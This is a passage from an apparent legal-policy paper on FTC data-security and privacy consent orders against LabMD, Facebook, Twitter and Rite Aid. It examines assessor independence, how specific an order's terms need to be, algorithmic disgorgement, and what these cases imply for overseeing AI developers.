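Hartzog and Solove answered the complaint about notice differently. They thought rules that become firmer case by case were easier on companies than a full set of requirements issued all at once, especially as the FTC drew on industry standards and asked only for reasonable security. They still thought the agency should tell companies more, by putting more detail in its complaints and publishing more closing letters, which explain why it ended an investigation without bringing a case. Closing letters would help because a complaint describes only security that the FTC found inadequate, and companies also need to know what was good enough.

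In *Due Process and the FTC's Fair and Reasonable Approach to Data Protection*, Semendyai (2016) accepted the FTC's approach but rejected this account of how companies get notice. He objected that the settlements are one-sided and that the FTC's view of what is unfair can change when new commissioners arrive. He argued that the reasonableness standard itself gives fair notice, because a company can follow its industry's accepted security practices and, if the FTC sues, expert witnesses can testify about what those practices were.

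Semendyai criticizes the Third Circuit for relying on "settlement documents," his term for complaints and consent orders together. The criticism is stronger for the orders, but Ambro had already discounted those. Friel and Ferguson (2016), two lawyers at BakerHostetler, gave another reason to discount them. Orders often include "fencing in," terms that go beyond what the law requires to keep a company well away from another violation. Friel and Ferguson concluded that the orders merely indicate best practices.

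Industry practice is a good source of notice when the industry has settled on its practices. Security experts, for example, had been recommending firewalls and strong passwords for years by 2008. Semendyai's approach gives a company much less to follow when a technology is new and its makers disagree about what is adequate.

### A patient file on a music-sharing network

LabMD tested patients' samples for cancer. In about 2005 someone, probably its billing manager, installed LimeWire on the manager's work computer, against company policy. LimeWire was a program for sharing music and videos with millions of strangers, and the manager had set it to share everything in the "My Documents" folder. From July 2007 to May 2008 that folder held a 1,718-page file with the names, birth dates, Social Security numbers and laboratory test codes of 9,300 people.

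In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, Judge Tjoflat (2018) described how the file reached the government. Tiversa, a data security company, used LimeWire to download the file in February 2008 and then offered to sell LabMD its help. Tiversa falsely claimed that other people were searching for the file and downloading it. LabMD removed LimeWire and declined the offer. In 2009 the FTC obtained the file through an entity that Tiversa had created so that the agency would not have to send Tiversa a formal demand.

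In its 2013 complaint, the FTC listed seven broad failures, including poor staff training and outdated operating systems, and alleged that "taken together" they made LabMD's security unreasonable. An administrative law judge dismissed the case because the FTC had not proved that the failures caused substantial injury or were likely to. The commissioners reversed that decision in July 2016, finding that the disclosure was itself an injury to patients' privacy and that exposing the file to so many LimeWire users was likely to cause more harm. The FTC said its expert witnesses had identified medical identity theft as one such harm. The commissioners ordered LabMD to set up a security program and maintain it for at least twenty years, although the laboratory had already stopped operating.

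### Why the order failed

LabMD asked the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, to set the order aside. Many observers hoped that the court would decide what makes weak security unfair. Tjoflat said that substantial injury is not enough, and that an unfair practice must also offend a well-established policy found in the Constitution, a statute or the common law. He inferred that the FTC was relying on the common law of negligence, and assumed, without deciding, that LabMD's negligent failure to run a reasonable security program was an unfair practice. The court therefore never ruled on whether exposing a file is a substantial injury without proof that a criminal used it. Orrick's *The Devil Is in the Details* (2018), a law firm's commentary, regretted the missed chance and noted that the court had decided the case on a point that took up only six pages of the parties'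 briefs.

That point was the vagueness of the order, which required LabMD to maintain a "comprehensive information security program that is reasonably designed to protect" personal information. Microsoft had accepted nearly the same wording in 2002. Tjoflat wrote that the order required LabMD to meet "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness" without prohibiting any specific conduct.

To show why this mattered, he imagined the FTC trying to enforce the same words as a court injunction. A judge can hold a company in contempt and impose sanctions only on clear and convincing proof that it broke the injunction's terms. Suppose the FTC says that LabMD's program is unreasonable because it lacks a measure, x. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable program does not need x, and an equally qualified expert for the FTC disagrees. Because x is not in the injunction, the judge has no basis for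 choosing between them, and the FTC cannot prove a violation.

A judge who ordered LabMD to adopt a security measure that the injunction did not require would be rewriting the injunction at a hearing meant only to decide whether LabMD had obeyed it. If that measure did not satisfy the FTC, the agency could come back and demand another, and then another. Tjoflat compared this to making the FTC LabMD's chief executive and the court its operating officer. He applied the same reasoning to the civil penalties for violating an FTC order. The Supreme Court had held in 1965 that such orders should be "clear and precise" because the penalties are so severe.

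The hypothetical is more persuasive for close cases than for obvious ones. Judges and juries in negligence trials routinely choose between experts, and few experts would defend leaving Social Security numbers unencrypted on an open network. But the Eleventh Circuit vacated the whole order rather than preserving it for obvious cases. Tjoflat suggested that a narrow order requiring LabMD to stop employees from installing unauthorized programs might have been enforceable. Such an order would have covered LimeWire but not most of the other alleged failures.

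The Third and Eleventh Circuits reached opposite results, but their rulings are compatible because Wyndham objected to the vagueness of a statute and LabMD to the vagueness of an order. The Third Circuit held that a general standard of reasonable care gave enough notice for the FTC to bring a case. It is fair to expect an order to be more precise, because the FTC writes it after investigating the company and learning what went wrong. An order that required an AI developer only to test its models "reasonably" would be vague in the same way as the order against LabMD.

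The FTC had used this clause for more than fifteen years before the Eleventh Circuit struck it down. Companies that signed it could no longer challenge it in court, so its long use showed that companies would agree to it but not whether a judge would enforce it. The ruling binds only courts in three states, but Section 5(c) lets a company contesting an FTC order seek review in any circuit where it does business, so a national company could choose the Eleventh.

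### The orders after 2019

The FTC began to rewrite its standard order within a year. Andrew Smith, who then ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, explained the changes in a January 2020 blog post, *New and improved FTC data security orders* (Smith, 2020). He gave the LabMD ruling and a December 2018 public hearing as reasons. He also listed seven orders from 2019 that used the new approach, including those against the credit bureau Equifax and DealerBuilt, which sells software to car dealers.

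The DealerBuilt case shows how the FTC had begun matching an order's terms to its allegations. According to the FTC (2019), an employee attached a storage device to the company's backup network and left an insecure connection open for 18 months. In late 2016 a hacker used that connection to reach unencrypted data on about 12.5 million people. DealerBuilt found out when a dealer asked why its customers' data was on the internet. The FTC (2019) approved the final order in September 2019, after a comment period.

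LabMD's order had required a program "reasonably designed" to protect data, while DealerBuilt's requires "Encryption of all Social Security numbers and financial account information" on its networks. DealerBuilt must also limit incoming database connections to approved addresses, inventory its devices every year, scan for vulnerabilities every four months, and have testers try to break in once a year. A judge could decide whether the company had done these things without choosing between two theories of good security.

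The second change concerned the independent assessor, who still reports every two years. Under the FTC's order, the assessor must identify the evidence for each finding, explain why it is sufficient and never rely solely on what managers say. The assessor must keep the documents for five years and hand them over within ten days if the FTC asks, with no exception for trade secrets or legal privilege. An FTC official can reject the company's choice of assessor, and the company may not mislead the assessor about any important fact. But DealerBuilt must send the FTC only its first assessment, and later ones if agency staff request them.

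Senior managers also became answerable for compliance. Each year a senior manager at DealerBuilt must certify to the FTC that the company has carried out the order and that the manager knows of no serious violation that remains both uncorrected and undisclosed. A manager can therefore sign truthfully without mentioning a violation that the company has already fixed. The company must also present its security program to its board at least once a year. In support of involving senior leaders, Smith cited a 2013 study that linked having a technology executive in top management to a 35 percent lower probability of reported breaches. The order does not regulate who sits in top management, however, and companies that promote such executives may differ in other ways.

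Doug Meal, who had represented Wyndham against the FTC, and three other lawyers criticized the new orders in *FTC Data Security Consent Orders Are New But Not Improved* (Meal, Visser and colleagues, 2020), a play on Smith's phrase. *New and improved*, a post from UNC School of Law, raised the question of whether the orders would survive another challenge.

The answer probably depends on the clause. The duty to encrypt Social Security numbers is specific enough to satisfy Tjoflat's objection. DealerBuilt's order also requires a comprehensive program that "protects" personal information, with safeguards that "control for" the risks the company identifies. The FTC dropped the words "reasonably designed," which makes the duty stricter on its face but no more precise. If DealerBuilt had every named safeguard in place and a hacker still got in, the FTC would have to rely on that general language,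 and experts could disagree about what it requires, as the two experts do in Tjoflat's hypothetical.

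## Facebook's privacy orders of 2012 and 2019

LabMD's order failed in court because it did not specify what the company had to do. Facebook's 2012 order used similar general language, but the supervision failed before any judge had to interpret it. An outside firm reported that Facebook's privacy controls were working during years when, the FTC later alleged, Facebook was breaking the order. In 2019 the FTC announced a settlement with a $5 billion penalty and a much stricter order, which took effect in 2020. The FTC has been trying to tighten that order since 2023.

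### What Facebook agreed to in 2012

The complaint, reprinted in the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Decisions*, alleged that Facebook misled users about who could see their information. A user could restrict a profile to "Only Friends," but any app that one of those friends used could still read the user's birthday, photos, workplace and other details. In December 2009 Facebook made friend lists and some other information public, overriding the choices of users who had restricted access to it. Before the change, about 586,000 users had been blocking their friends' apps from seeing any of their information.

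Facebook denied the allegations and paid nothing. The final order, dated July 27, 2012, barred the company from misrepresenting how it protected users' information. Facebook had to notify users separately and get their express consent before sharing information in ways that materially exceeded their privacy settings. It also had to set up a privacy program closely modeled on the security program in Microsoft's 2002 order, with controls that Facebook chose and tested itself. The order was to last twenty years, or longer if the government went to court over a violation.

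The consent rule exempted sharing "initiated by another user," provided that it did not materially exceed the first user's privacy settings. Facebook could therefore keep giving apps information about their users' friends. J. Thomas Rosch, the one commissioner who voted against the order, doubted that it covered enough of what apps did. The majority replied that Facebook would be liable if an app's conduct contradicted Facebook's own promises about privacy. The 2019 case rested largely on such promises, but by then apps had been collecting friends' data for years.

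### How the assessments worked

Facebook had to obtain an assessment of its privacy program after 180 days and then every two years for twenty years. It chose and paid the assessor, although an FTC official could reject its choice. The assessor had to be independent, follow generally accepted professional standards and have at least three years' experience in privacy. Facebook had to send the FTC only the first report. It kept the later ones and had to produce them within ten days if the agency asked.

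Each report had to list Facebook's privacy controls, explain why they suited the company and certify that they were effective enough to give "reasonable assurance" of privacy throughout the period. Facebook hired PwC, the accounting firm that also assessed Twitter. In its report for February 2015 to February 2017, PwC found the controls effective.

During that period, Facebook discovered the Cambridge Analytica affair. In 2014 a personality quiz had begun collecting data about the people who took it and their Facebook friends. Its developer broke Facebook's rules by passing the data to Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm. Facebook learned of this from a newspaper report in December 2015 and asked the firm to delete the data. It did not notify the affected users until 2018, when it estimated that there were as many as 87 million.

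The form of the assessment helps explain the favorable result. Facebook's management asserted in writing that the privacy program was effective, and PwC judged that assertion against criteria Facebook had set. An accountant can properly test such a claim by interviewing staff, inspecting records and checking samples, without asking whether the criteria cover the most serious risks. Friends' data had reached the quiz through a feature Facebook had built for that purpose, so no technical control had to fail. Facebook also had a policy against passing data on, but an assessor who confirmed that the policy existed and that staff sometimes enforced it could miss that they enforced it unevenly.

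The order did not require Facebook to report incidents to the assessor or the FTC. Facebook had to keep for five years any documents that called its compliance into question, but the FTC would see them only if it knew to ask. The agency opened its investigation in 2018, after the affair had become a public scandal.

Facebook paid PwC, its assessor, which gave it influence over a firm that might want to be hired again. This is a good reason for concern but does not prove that PwC softened its findings. An assessor with no financial interest in Facebook's approval could have reached the same result by using management's criteria and testing only the controls on management's list.

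### The $5 billion settlement

On July 24, 2019, the Justice Department filed a complaint against Facebook and a proposed settlement. The FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority*, a 2025 ruling that recounts the case, lists three alleged violations of the 2012 order: misrepresenting how far users could control their data, misrepresenting what data Facebook made available to outsiders, and failing to maintain a reasonable privacy program. For example, Facebook had promised to stop giving apps the data of users' friends, but many developers still had access. It was also allegedly more lenient with developers that brought in significant revenue.

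The complaint added a Section 5 charge that Facebook had collected phone numbers for a security feature without disclosing that it also used them for advertising. Twitter paid a penalty for the same kind of conduct three years later.

In an opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2020), Judge Timothy Kelly called Facebook's alleged conduct "stunning" but approved the settlement in April 2020. The FTC then replaced the 2012 terms. The main changes to supervision were these:

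| | 2012 order | 2020 order |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of assessor | Facebook chooses and pays; the FTC can reject the choice | The same |
| Evidence for findings | No limit on relying on managers' statements | The assessor must gather and test evidence itself and not rely primarily on managers' statements |
| Oversight inside the company | An employee in charge of the privacy program | An independent board committee that meets the assessor without management present |
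| Personal responsibility | None specified | Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must certify compliance |
| New products | Privacy risks in product design form part of a general risk assessment | A documented privacy review before each new or changed product, service or practice |
| Incidents | No duty to report | Facebook must report any compromise of the data of 500 or more users |

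The compliance officers answer to the board committee, and Zuckerberg cannot remove them. According to the FTC (2019), Zuckerberg and the officers must separately certify every quarter that the privacy program complies with the order, and every year that the company as a whole does. Anyone who signs a false certification can personally face civil and criminal penalties. Facebook also must not mislead the assessor, according to the legal news site JD Supra.

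Some of the new duties addressed particular allegations. Facebook had to supervise outside apps more closely and act against developers who broke its rules. It could no longer target ads using phone numbers collected for security.

### The majority and the two dissents

The FTC approved the settlement by three votes to two. In *Prepared Remarks of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson*, Wilson (2019) said the settlement gave users "meaningful and immediate protections" and would deter both Facebook and other companies. She praised the order for putting "privacy guardrails at every level of the company."

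In a joint statement, Wilson and the other two members of the majority, Joe Simons and Noah Phillips, argued that the FTC was unlikely to do better in court. The penalty was about 9 percent of Facebook's 2018 revenue and far above any earlier privacy penalty. A trial would have taken years, and a judge who ruled for the FTC would not have let it reorganize Facebook as it pleased. They also thought that Congress, not the FTC, should decide how much personal data companies may collect and use to sell advertising.

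In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, Chopra (2019) attributed the violations to Facebook's advertising business, which made money from watching what users did, and thought the settlement left that cause in place. He reasoned that a company would keep collecting more data under any set of procedures if doing so was profitable. In a passage quoted by the Consumer Federation of America (2019), he objected that the new order let Facebook "decide for itself how much information it can harvest," as long as it documented its decisions.

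Chopra also wanted breaking the law to be riskier than obeying it. He doubted that the $5 billion penalty achieved this, because Facebook might have gained more from the violations. He also criticized the settlement for protecting Facebook's executives, since it released the company, its officers and its directors from claims that they had violated the 2012 order before June 12, 2019. Zuckerberg therefore paid nothing for any earlier violations, although he became personally answerable for future certifications.

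Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, the other dissenter, wanted the FTC to sue both Facebook and Zuckerberg. She was "skeptical that [the settlement's] terms will have a meaningful disciplining effect," according to NewsBusters' *FTC Commissioner Wants to Take Zuckerberg to Court* (2019). She thought the penalty was too small, the release was too broad, and the order placed too few limits on how Facebook collected, used and shared data. She accepted the risk of losing because a public trial would have brought out evidence about how the company had behaved. Facebook's share price had risen when news of the fine leaked, according to MIT Technology Review's *Forget the fine we should have taken Facebook to court*. Investors may have been relieved to know the amount, but they evidently did not expect the settlement to damage the business.

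The FTC could still have demanded restrictions on data collection in a settlement. The majority had a good point about the limits of a trial, but those limits did not apply to a settlement. Facebook would have had to agree to the restrictions, and the FTC's only leverage was its willingness to sue.

A later case suggests that a trial could have produced a larger sum. In October 2026 a judge ordered Meta, formerly Facebook, to pay New Mexico $25 billion after a jury found that it had deceived users about privacy and content, according to Associated Press' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion over Cambridge Analytica breach* (2026). That is five times what the FTC had accepted for the whole country. But the award came more than seven years after the FTC's settlement, under a different law, and an appeal could reduce it. It also does little to address Chopra's objection, because he wanted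 restrictions on the business as well as a larger payment.

### The attempt to tighten the order

The first assessment under the new order covered October 2020 to April 2021. The assessor found gaps and weaknesses in Meta's privacy program that, according to the FTC, together posed substantial risks to the public. PwC had reported favorably on the earlier program, so the stricter rules may have made the assessor more willing or able to find problems. The finding also partly supports the dissenters, because a new committee and a set of certifications had not produced a sound program in the first year.

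In May 2023 the FTC proposed to change the order without Meta's consent. It relied on the assessor's findings and also alleged that Meta had misstated how long apps could receive data about people who had stopped using them, and that coding errors in Messenger Kids, its messaging service for children, had let children talk to people their parents had not approved. The errors dated from 2017 to 2019, before the new order took effect.

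The proposal would have barred Meta from making money from data about users under 18. It would also have stopped Meta from releasing any new or changed product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy program complied fully and had no material gaps. The law firm Kelley Drye objected in *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data* that this would make the assessor "the master of all new launches" on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. This is a real drawback, since a defect in one service could delay an unrelated improvement in another. But the clause would have given Meta a strong reason to fix problems quickly, which a report every two years does not.

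Meta responded that it had cooperated with the FTC, and that the agency had acted after nearly a year of silence and just before the first full two-year assessment. The company argued that the FTC could not rewrite a consent order unless the company agreed. Its lawyers told the commissioners in November 2024 that if Meta had broken the order, the remedy was to seek contempt or civil penalties in court.

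Meta also took the dispute to court in two separate cases. In the first, it asked Judge Kelly to block the FTC because he had approved the settlement. Kelly refused in November 2023, reasoning that his judgment had required Meta to pay the penalty and accept a new FTC order but had not itself directed Meta to obey that order's terms. According to MediaPost's *Meta Renews Battle With FTC Over Teen Data*, the federal appeals court in Washington reversed his decision in May 2025 and sent the case back to him to consider Meta's arguments.

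The second case is a constitutional challenge to the FTC's procedure. Meta objects, among other things, that the commissioners act as both prosecutor and judge and that the company gets no jury. Judge Randolph Moss refused to halt the FTC's proceeding in March 2024. The D.C. Circuit (2024) also refused, calling the dispute "the third round in a long-running interchange" over consent orders that Meta had signed. In June 2024 the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that defendants have a right to a jury when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks civil penalties for fraud. The decision may help Meta less than it appears to, because the FTC is seeking to impose new duties, not a penalty. In January 2025 the FTC's request to dismiss the challenge was still pending before Moss.

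The same month, the commissioners ruled that they had the power to modify consent orders, subject to the appeal then pending. Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman that month, agreed in part. The government has continued to defend that power. In April 2026 it told Kelly that Meta had settled knowing that the law let the FTC change its own orders, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt* (2026). Meta replied at a hearing in November that only the court could change them. The new terms still did not bind Meta three and a half years after the FTC proposed them.

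If Meta wins, orders of this kind would be harder to tighten, but they could also be harder to abandon, because an agency that needs a judge's permission to add a duty would presumably also need it to remove one. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a federal judge refused to approve a settlement that would have canceled an earlier consent decree between the FTC and TikTok.

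### Twitter under a new owner

Twitter also remained under an order after breaching its 2011 one, and the 2022 replacement had stricter terms. Elon Musk bought the company five months later, and within two weeks its heads of privacy, information security and compliance had all resigned. The order still applied, but Musk had to find other people to carry it out.

Some evidence suggests that the order still restrained Twitter. In late 2022 Musk told staff to give outside journalists full access to the company's internal systems. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, told Congress in 2024 that long-serving security employees had limited what the journalists could see. FTC staff learned this by questioning people at the company, not from an assessor's report. Compliance in this case depended heavily on a few employees who knew the order and were prepared to resist their employer.

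Musk's company has tried twice to get out of the order. A federal judge in California rejected the first attempt in 2023. In the second, a petition filed with the FTC in May 2026, X called the terms an imposition on "a company that no longer exists," as quoted in MediaPost's *Musk To FTC* (2026). Twelve states led by Iowa supported X, while privacy groups opposed it, according to MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026).

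Outsiders cannot easily assess X's claim that the order holds back AI work. Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026) observed that the order has not stopped X from using Americans' posts by default to train Grok, its AI chatbot. If a new owner were enough to end an order, a company could escape its duties by being sold, even if it kept the same users and data.

### Which weaknesses the 2020 order repaired

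The greatest weakness in Facebook's first order was that management supplied both the list of controls and much of the evidence about them. The 2020 order largely fixed the problem with the evidence. The assessor now gathers evidence independently and meets directors without managers present, and so is more likely to find what managers would prefer to leave out. Facebook must also report serious compromises of users' data to the FTC, although this duty would not necessarily cover a harmful use of data that the company had shared on purpose.

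The 2019 order names more of the required safeguards than the 2012 order did, but Meta still designs most of its privacy program and judges which risks are acceptable. The certifications make executives pay attention to whether the company follows its procedures, but they do not make a privacy-invasive product unlawful if the company has reviewed it, documented the risks and told users the truth.

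Meta still selects and pays the assessor, which creates a conflict of interest. The FTC could reduce it by choosing the firm itself and fixing in advance the fee that Meta pays. An order against an AI developer would need the same protection, and probably more, because few firms can test the most capable models and many of those firms depend on developers for access or income.

The assessor still cannot delay a product under the 2020 order. It can report a serious weakness, but the FTC must then persuade Meta to act, seek penalties in court or try to change the order. The 2023 proposal would have made a satisfactory assessment a condition of release.

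## Rite Aid and the duty to test facial recognition

In December 2023, seven months after the FTC proposed to make Meta's product launches depend on a satisfactory assessment, the drugstore chain Rite Aid accepted a similar condition for facial recognition alone. It agreed not to use the technology for five years, and after that to use it only if it had tested the system and could control the risks. The settlement gave the FTC its first full set of testing and monitoring terms for an AI system. Rite Aid closed its last stores before the ban ended, so it never had to run the tests.

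### How the system worked

From about 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores, mostly in large cities, to spot people it suspected of earlier shoplifting or other crimes. This account comes from the FTC's complaint, whose allegations no court tested. Rite Aid said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations about facial recognition.

Two outside companies helped Rite Aid build a watchlist. According to the FTC, store employees uploaded many of the pictures, which were often blurry stills from security cameras or photos taken on phones. Some images came from news stories. Rite Aid told store security to "push for as many enrollments as possible," and the list grew to tens of thousands of people. Rite Aid kept the images indefinitely, according to an analysis by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

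When the system matched a customer to the watchlist, it alerted employees on their work phones. The alert did not include a confidence score, so employees could not tell a strong match from a weak one. Most entries carried the instruction "Approach and Identify," which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if the person refused.

Many of the alerts were plainly wrong. In one five-day period, the system generated more than 900 alerts for the same person at over 130 Rite Aid stores from New York to Seattle. In May 2020, employees in the Bronx uploaded a picture that produced over 1,000 alerts in the following months, 99 percent of them from the Los Angeles area.

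Employees acting on false matches followed customers, searched them, accused them in front of their families and made them leave without their medicine. CBS News, citing the complaint, reported that employees searched an 11-year-old girl, whose mother missed work because the child was so upset. The FTC also alleged that false matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian neighborhoods than in mainly White ones. Rite Aid did not tell customers about the system and discouraged employees from revealing it.

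### What Rite Aid did not check

The first vendor's terms expressly disclaimed any warranty that the product was accurate. Rite Aid used it without asking whether anyone had tested it. Rite Aid knew about the false matches by the time it turned to a second vendor, but again did not ask for test results. It set standards for image quality and then ignored them. Its training mostly taught employees how to use the website and add new faces.

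Rite Aid also failed to keep accurate records of what happened after an alert, so it could not work out how often the system was wrong. The second system let employees report a "bad match," but Rite Aid did not enforce its rule that they do so. After the pilot, an internal presentation in favor of expanding the program named only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance," as Fortune (2023) reported.

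The FTC charged that Rite Aid's use of facial recognition without reasonable precautions was an unfair practice. It also alleged that Rite Aid had broken a 2010 data security order by failing to vet its vendors properly, for example by relying on conversations with "high risk" vendors and keeping no supporting documents. That order seems to have helped the FTC start its investigation. According to Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023), the agency began investigating Rite Aid's compliance with the order in 2020, the year Reuters published an investigation of the facial recognition program. Rite Aid paid no fine, even for the alleged violation of the order.

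### The order, term by term

A federal judge in Pennsylvania entered the settlement on February 26, 2024, according to the FTC. Except for the ban and the data breach term, the duties below apply to any automated biometric system Rite Aid might later use for security or surveillance, whether or not it recognizes faces.

Most of the terms impose one of three kinds of duty. An evaluation duty requires a company to test a system for specified risks before or during use. A monitoring duty requires it to watch the system in operation and act on what it finds. An incident duty requires it to record, investigate and report specified harmful events or failures.

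| Term | What Rite Aid had to do | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Use no facial recognition for security or surveillance, in stores or online, for five years | A prohibition |
| Risk assessment | Assess in writing, before use and every year, how errors could harm customers and whether some groups would suffer more | Evaluation |
| Testing | Test accuracy before use and at least once a year | Evaluation |
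| Staff training | Train operators every year to interpret matches and understand the system's limits | Monitoring |
| Program review | Review the whole program every year and report to the board or senior officers | Monitoring |
| Shutdown | Stop using the system if it cannot control the risks | Monitoring |
| Notice of use and enrollment | Post clear notices and tell people in writing when it adds them to the database | Disclosure, which helps people report errors |
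| Notice of action | Tell customers in writing when it acts against them because of a match | Incident |
| Complaints | Investigate each complaint and give a substantive answer within 30 days | Incident |
| Data breaches | Tell the FTC within 72 hours about a breach affecting more than 500 people | Incident |

The risk assessment had to cover much more than the software. IAPP's list of required factors includes how the developers built the algorithms, who lives near each store, how accuracy differs between groups, and whether customers can avoid the system without losing access to the store. The tests had to closely match real operating conditions, according to DLA Piper's *Ensuring ethical AI* (2024). A system that works well on sharp portraits may fail on the blurry phone pictures that Rite Aid's employees were uploading.

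These terms are much more specific than the order that the Eleventh Circuit threw out in LabMD's case. A judge could easily determine whether Rite Aid had tested a system in the past year or answered a complaint in 30 days. The shutdown term is harder to apply because the published descriptions give no maximum error rate. The FTC's announcement describes a duty to stop if Rite Aid "cannot control potential risks to consumers." The agency's guidance for businesses describes a stricter duty to shut the system down once Rite Aid has reason to believe that inaccuracies contribute to a risk of harm. Every facial recognition system makes some mistakes, so the stricter version comes close to a permanent ban. Under the looser version, experts could disagree about what counts as control.

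Supervision of the testing was also weak. Rite Aid's chief executive had to certify compliance to the FTC every year. An independent assessor had to check the company's information security program every two years, but the FTC did not describe a similar assessment of the biometric tests. Alvaro Bedoya, then an FTC commissioner, seemed to recognize the gap. Morrison Foerster's *The FTC Brings Algorithmic Bias into Sharp Focus* quotes his warning that future violators "should be ready to accept the appointment of an independent assessor."

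The duties to report incidents had a similar gap. Neither the FTC nor Mayer Brown lists any duty to report false matches to the agency. Rite Aid had to tell the FTC within days if hackers stole the watchlist, but if the system led to a hundred wrongful accusations, it apparently had to tell only the customers. An order for an AI developer would need to treat harmful model behavior, as well as data loss, as an incident.

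### Deleting models as well as data

Rite Aid also had to delete the photos and videos from its facial recognition program, along with any models or algorithms derived from them. The FTC had used this remedy, often called algorithmic disgorgement, against the photo storage company Everalbum in 2021.

Everalbum told users of its Ever app that it would not apply facial recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on. For most users the feature was on by default, and until April 2019 they could not turn it off. The FTC alleged that the company combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop its own facial recognition technology. According to Harvard's JOLT Digest, the company sold the technology to businesses under the name Ever AI, later Paravision. It also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, though it had promised to delete them.

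The settlement, which the FTC finalized in May 2021, required Everalbum to delete those photos and any facial recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. If Everalbum had lost only the photos, it could have kept selling the technology it had developed with them. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI training data, argues that letting companies keep a model in such cases makes it rational to break the law whenever the expected penalty is lower than the price of a license.

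The remedy is less effective when another company has the model. Rite Aid had to tell outside companies to delete its images and anything derived from them, and to demand written confirmation, but those companies had not signed the order. The same problem arose in March 2026, when the FTC settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given nearly three million users' photos to Clarifai, a facial recognition company, in 2014. The settlement did not require Clarifai to delete anything, according to Riverfront Times' *Your 2014 OkCupid Profile Might Be Powering Facial Recognition Tech*. Clarifai deleted the photos anyway, twelve years after receiving them, and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*.

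### Why large models are harder to delete

Everalbum's models had one purpose, and the FTC could identify the datasets behind them. A large general-purpose model learns from an enormous mixture of material, and each item slightly affects a vast number of internal values, called parameters. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that nobody can cleanly find and erase one item's influence as they could delete a database record. The reliable method is to remove the item from the training data and retrain from scratch, which is often prohibitively expensive.

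Alternatives to full retraining have serious drawbacks. Some reduce the amount of retraining, but only if the developer prepared for this before training the original model. Others adjust the finished model to approximate one that was never trained on the data, but researchers designed nearly all of these for simpler systems, such as ones that sort images into fixed categories. A filter can block certain answers, but the data's influence stays in the model. A developer may also be unable to find all the material it has to remove, since training data is rarely organized by the person it concerns.

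*Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) is more hopeful, calling unlearning "a viable alternative" to destroying a model. For a consent order, the doubts of Bogen and colleagues matter more, because a regulator has to be able to check compliance. *AI Model Disgorgement* (2023) distinguishes methods that build deletion into training from methods whose success must be measured afterward. The first kind would be easier to enforce, because an assessor could inspect the developer's records instead of arguing about how much the deleted data still influences the model.

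Without such preparation, the FTC would have to choose between destroying the whole model and accepting an uncertain fix. Destruction is a severe penalty if only a tiny part of the training data was improper, and a regulator may be reluctant to impose it on a product that millions of people use.

Deletion is also poorly suited to preventing dangerous behavior. It punishes a company for how it got its data, but a model trained entirely on lawful data can still be dangerous. Bogen and colleagues point out that removing particular documents cannot target a general ability such as explaining how to make a toxic molecule, because a model can combine information from many harmless sources.

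### What happened to the terms

Bedoya wanted other companies to treat the order as "a baseline for what a comprehensive algorithmic fairness program should look like." Within a month, the law firm DLA Piper was giving advice that went well beyond facial recognition. It told companies that use automated systems for important decisions about people to test those systems at least yearly and to reconsider using any whose risks they could not fix. IAPP predicted that people would look back on the case as the first step toward "a common law of AI governance," although it acknowledged that the order bound only Rite Aid. Advice like DLA Piper's is good evidence that lawyers noticed the order's terms, but it does not show that their clients started testing.

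The FTC has not consistently required programs of this kind. The OkCupid order lasts 20 years and bars misrepresentations about privacy, but Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) notes that it does not require a privacy program, unlike many earlier orders. The FTC accused OkCupid of sharing data improperly, not of using a faulty system, so requiring accuracy tests would have made little sense. The lack of even a standard privacy program is stronger evidence of inconsistency, though the FTC imposed detailed security duties on Illuminate Education the same year. The agency has also withdrawn an order against Rytr, an AI writing company.

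Rite Aid was already bankrupt when it settled. It came out of bankruptcy in September 2024, owned by some of its creditors (Fortune, 2024), and filed again in May 2025. The FTC order still applied during the second bankruptcy, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rite Aid Sale of Customer Health Data Looms as Security Concern*. By early October, when the ban still had more than three years to run, Rite Aid had closed its last 89 stores (Bacon, 2025, *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business*).

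Other companies took over much of what was left of Rite Aid. The rival chain CVS acquired the prescription files of 626 pharmacies and was running 63 of the former stores, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). In December Rite Aid asked the bankruptcy court to let it sell its trademarks, customer loyalty data and other assets for $7.8 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rite Aid Seeks Nod on $7.8 Million Intellectual Property Sale* (2025). FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had warned in the bankruptcy of the genetic testing company 23andMe that a buyer must keep the seller's privacy promises. That principle protects customers' data but would not obviously require CVS to test a facial recognition system in a store it had taken over.

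### Harm that was easy to show

Rite Aid may be a poor model for cases about frontier AI, because the injuries had already happened and were easy to understand. An unfairness claim requires substantial injury, and the FTC could point to customers whom employees had searched or thrown out. Anyone could also see, without an expert's help, that one person had not visited 130 stores across the country in five days.

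Errors in facial recognition are also fairly easy to count, since the customer either is the person on the watchlist or isn't. Dangerous abilities in a general-purpose model are much harder to measure. Bogen and colleagues describe how researchers often test for them with multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, but the answers are only a proxy for what someone could do with the model's help. A model that might help someone build a weapon also may not have hurt anyone yet.

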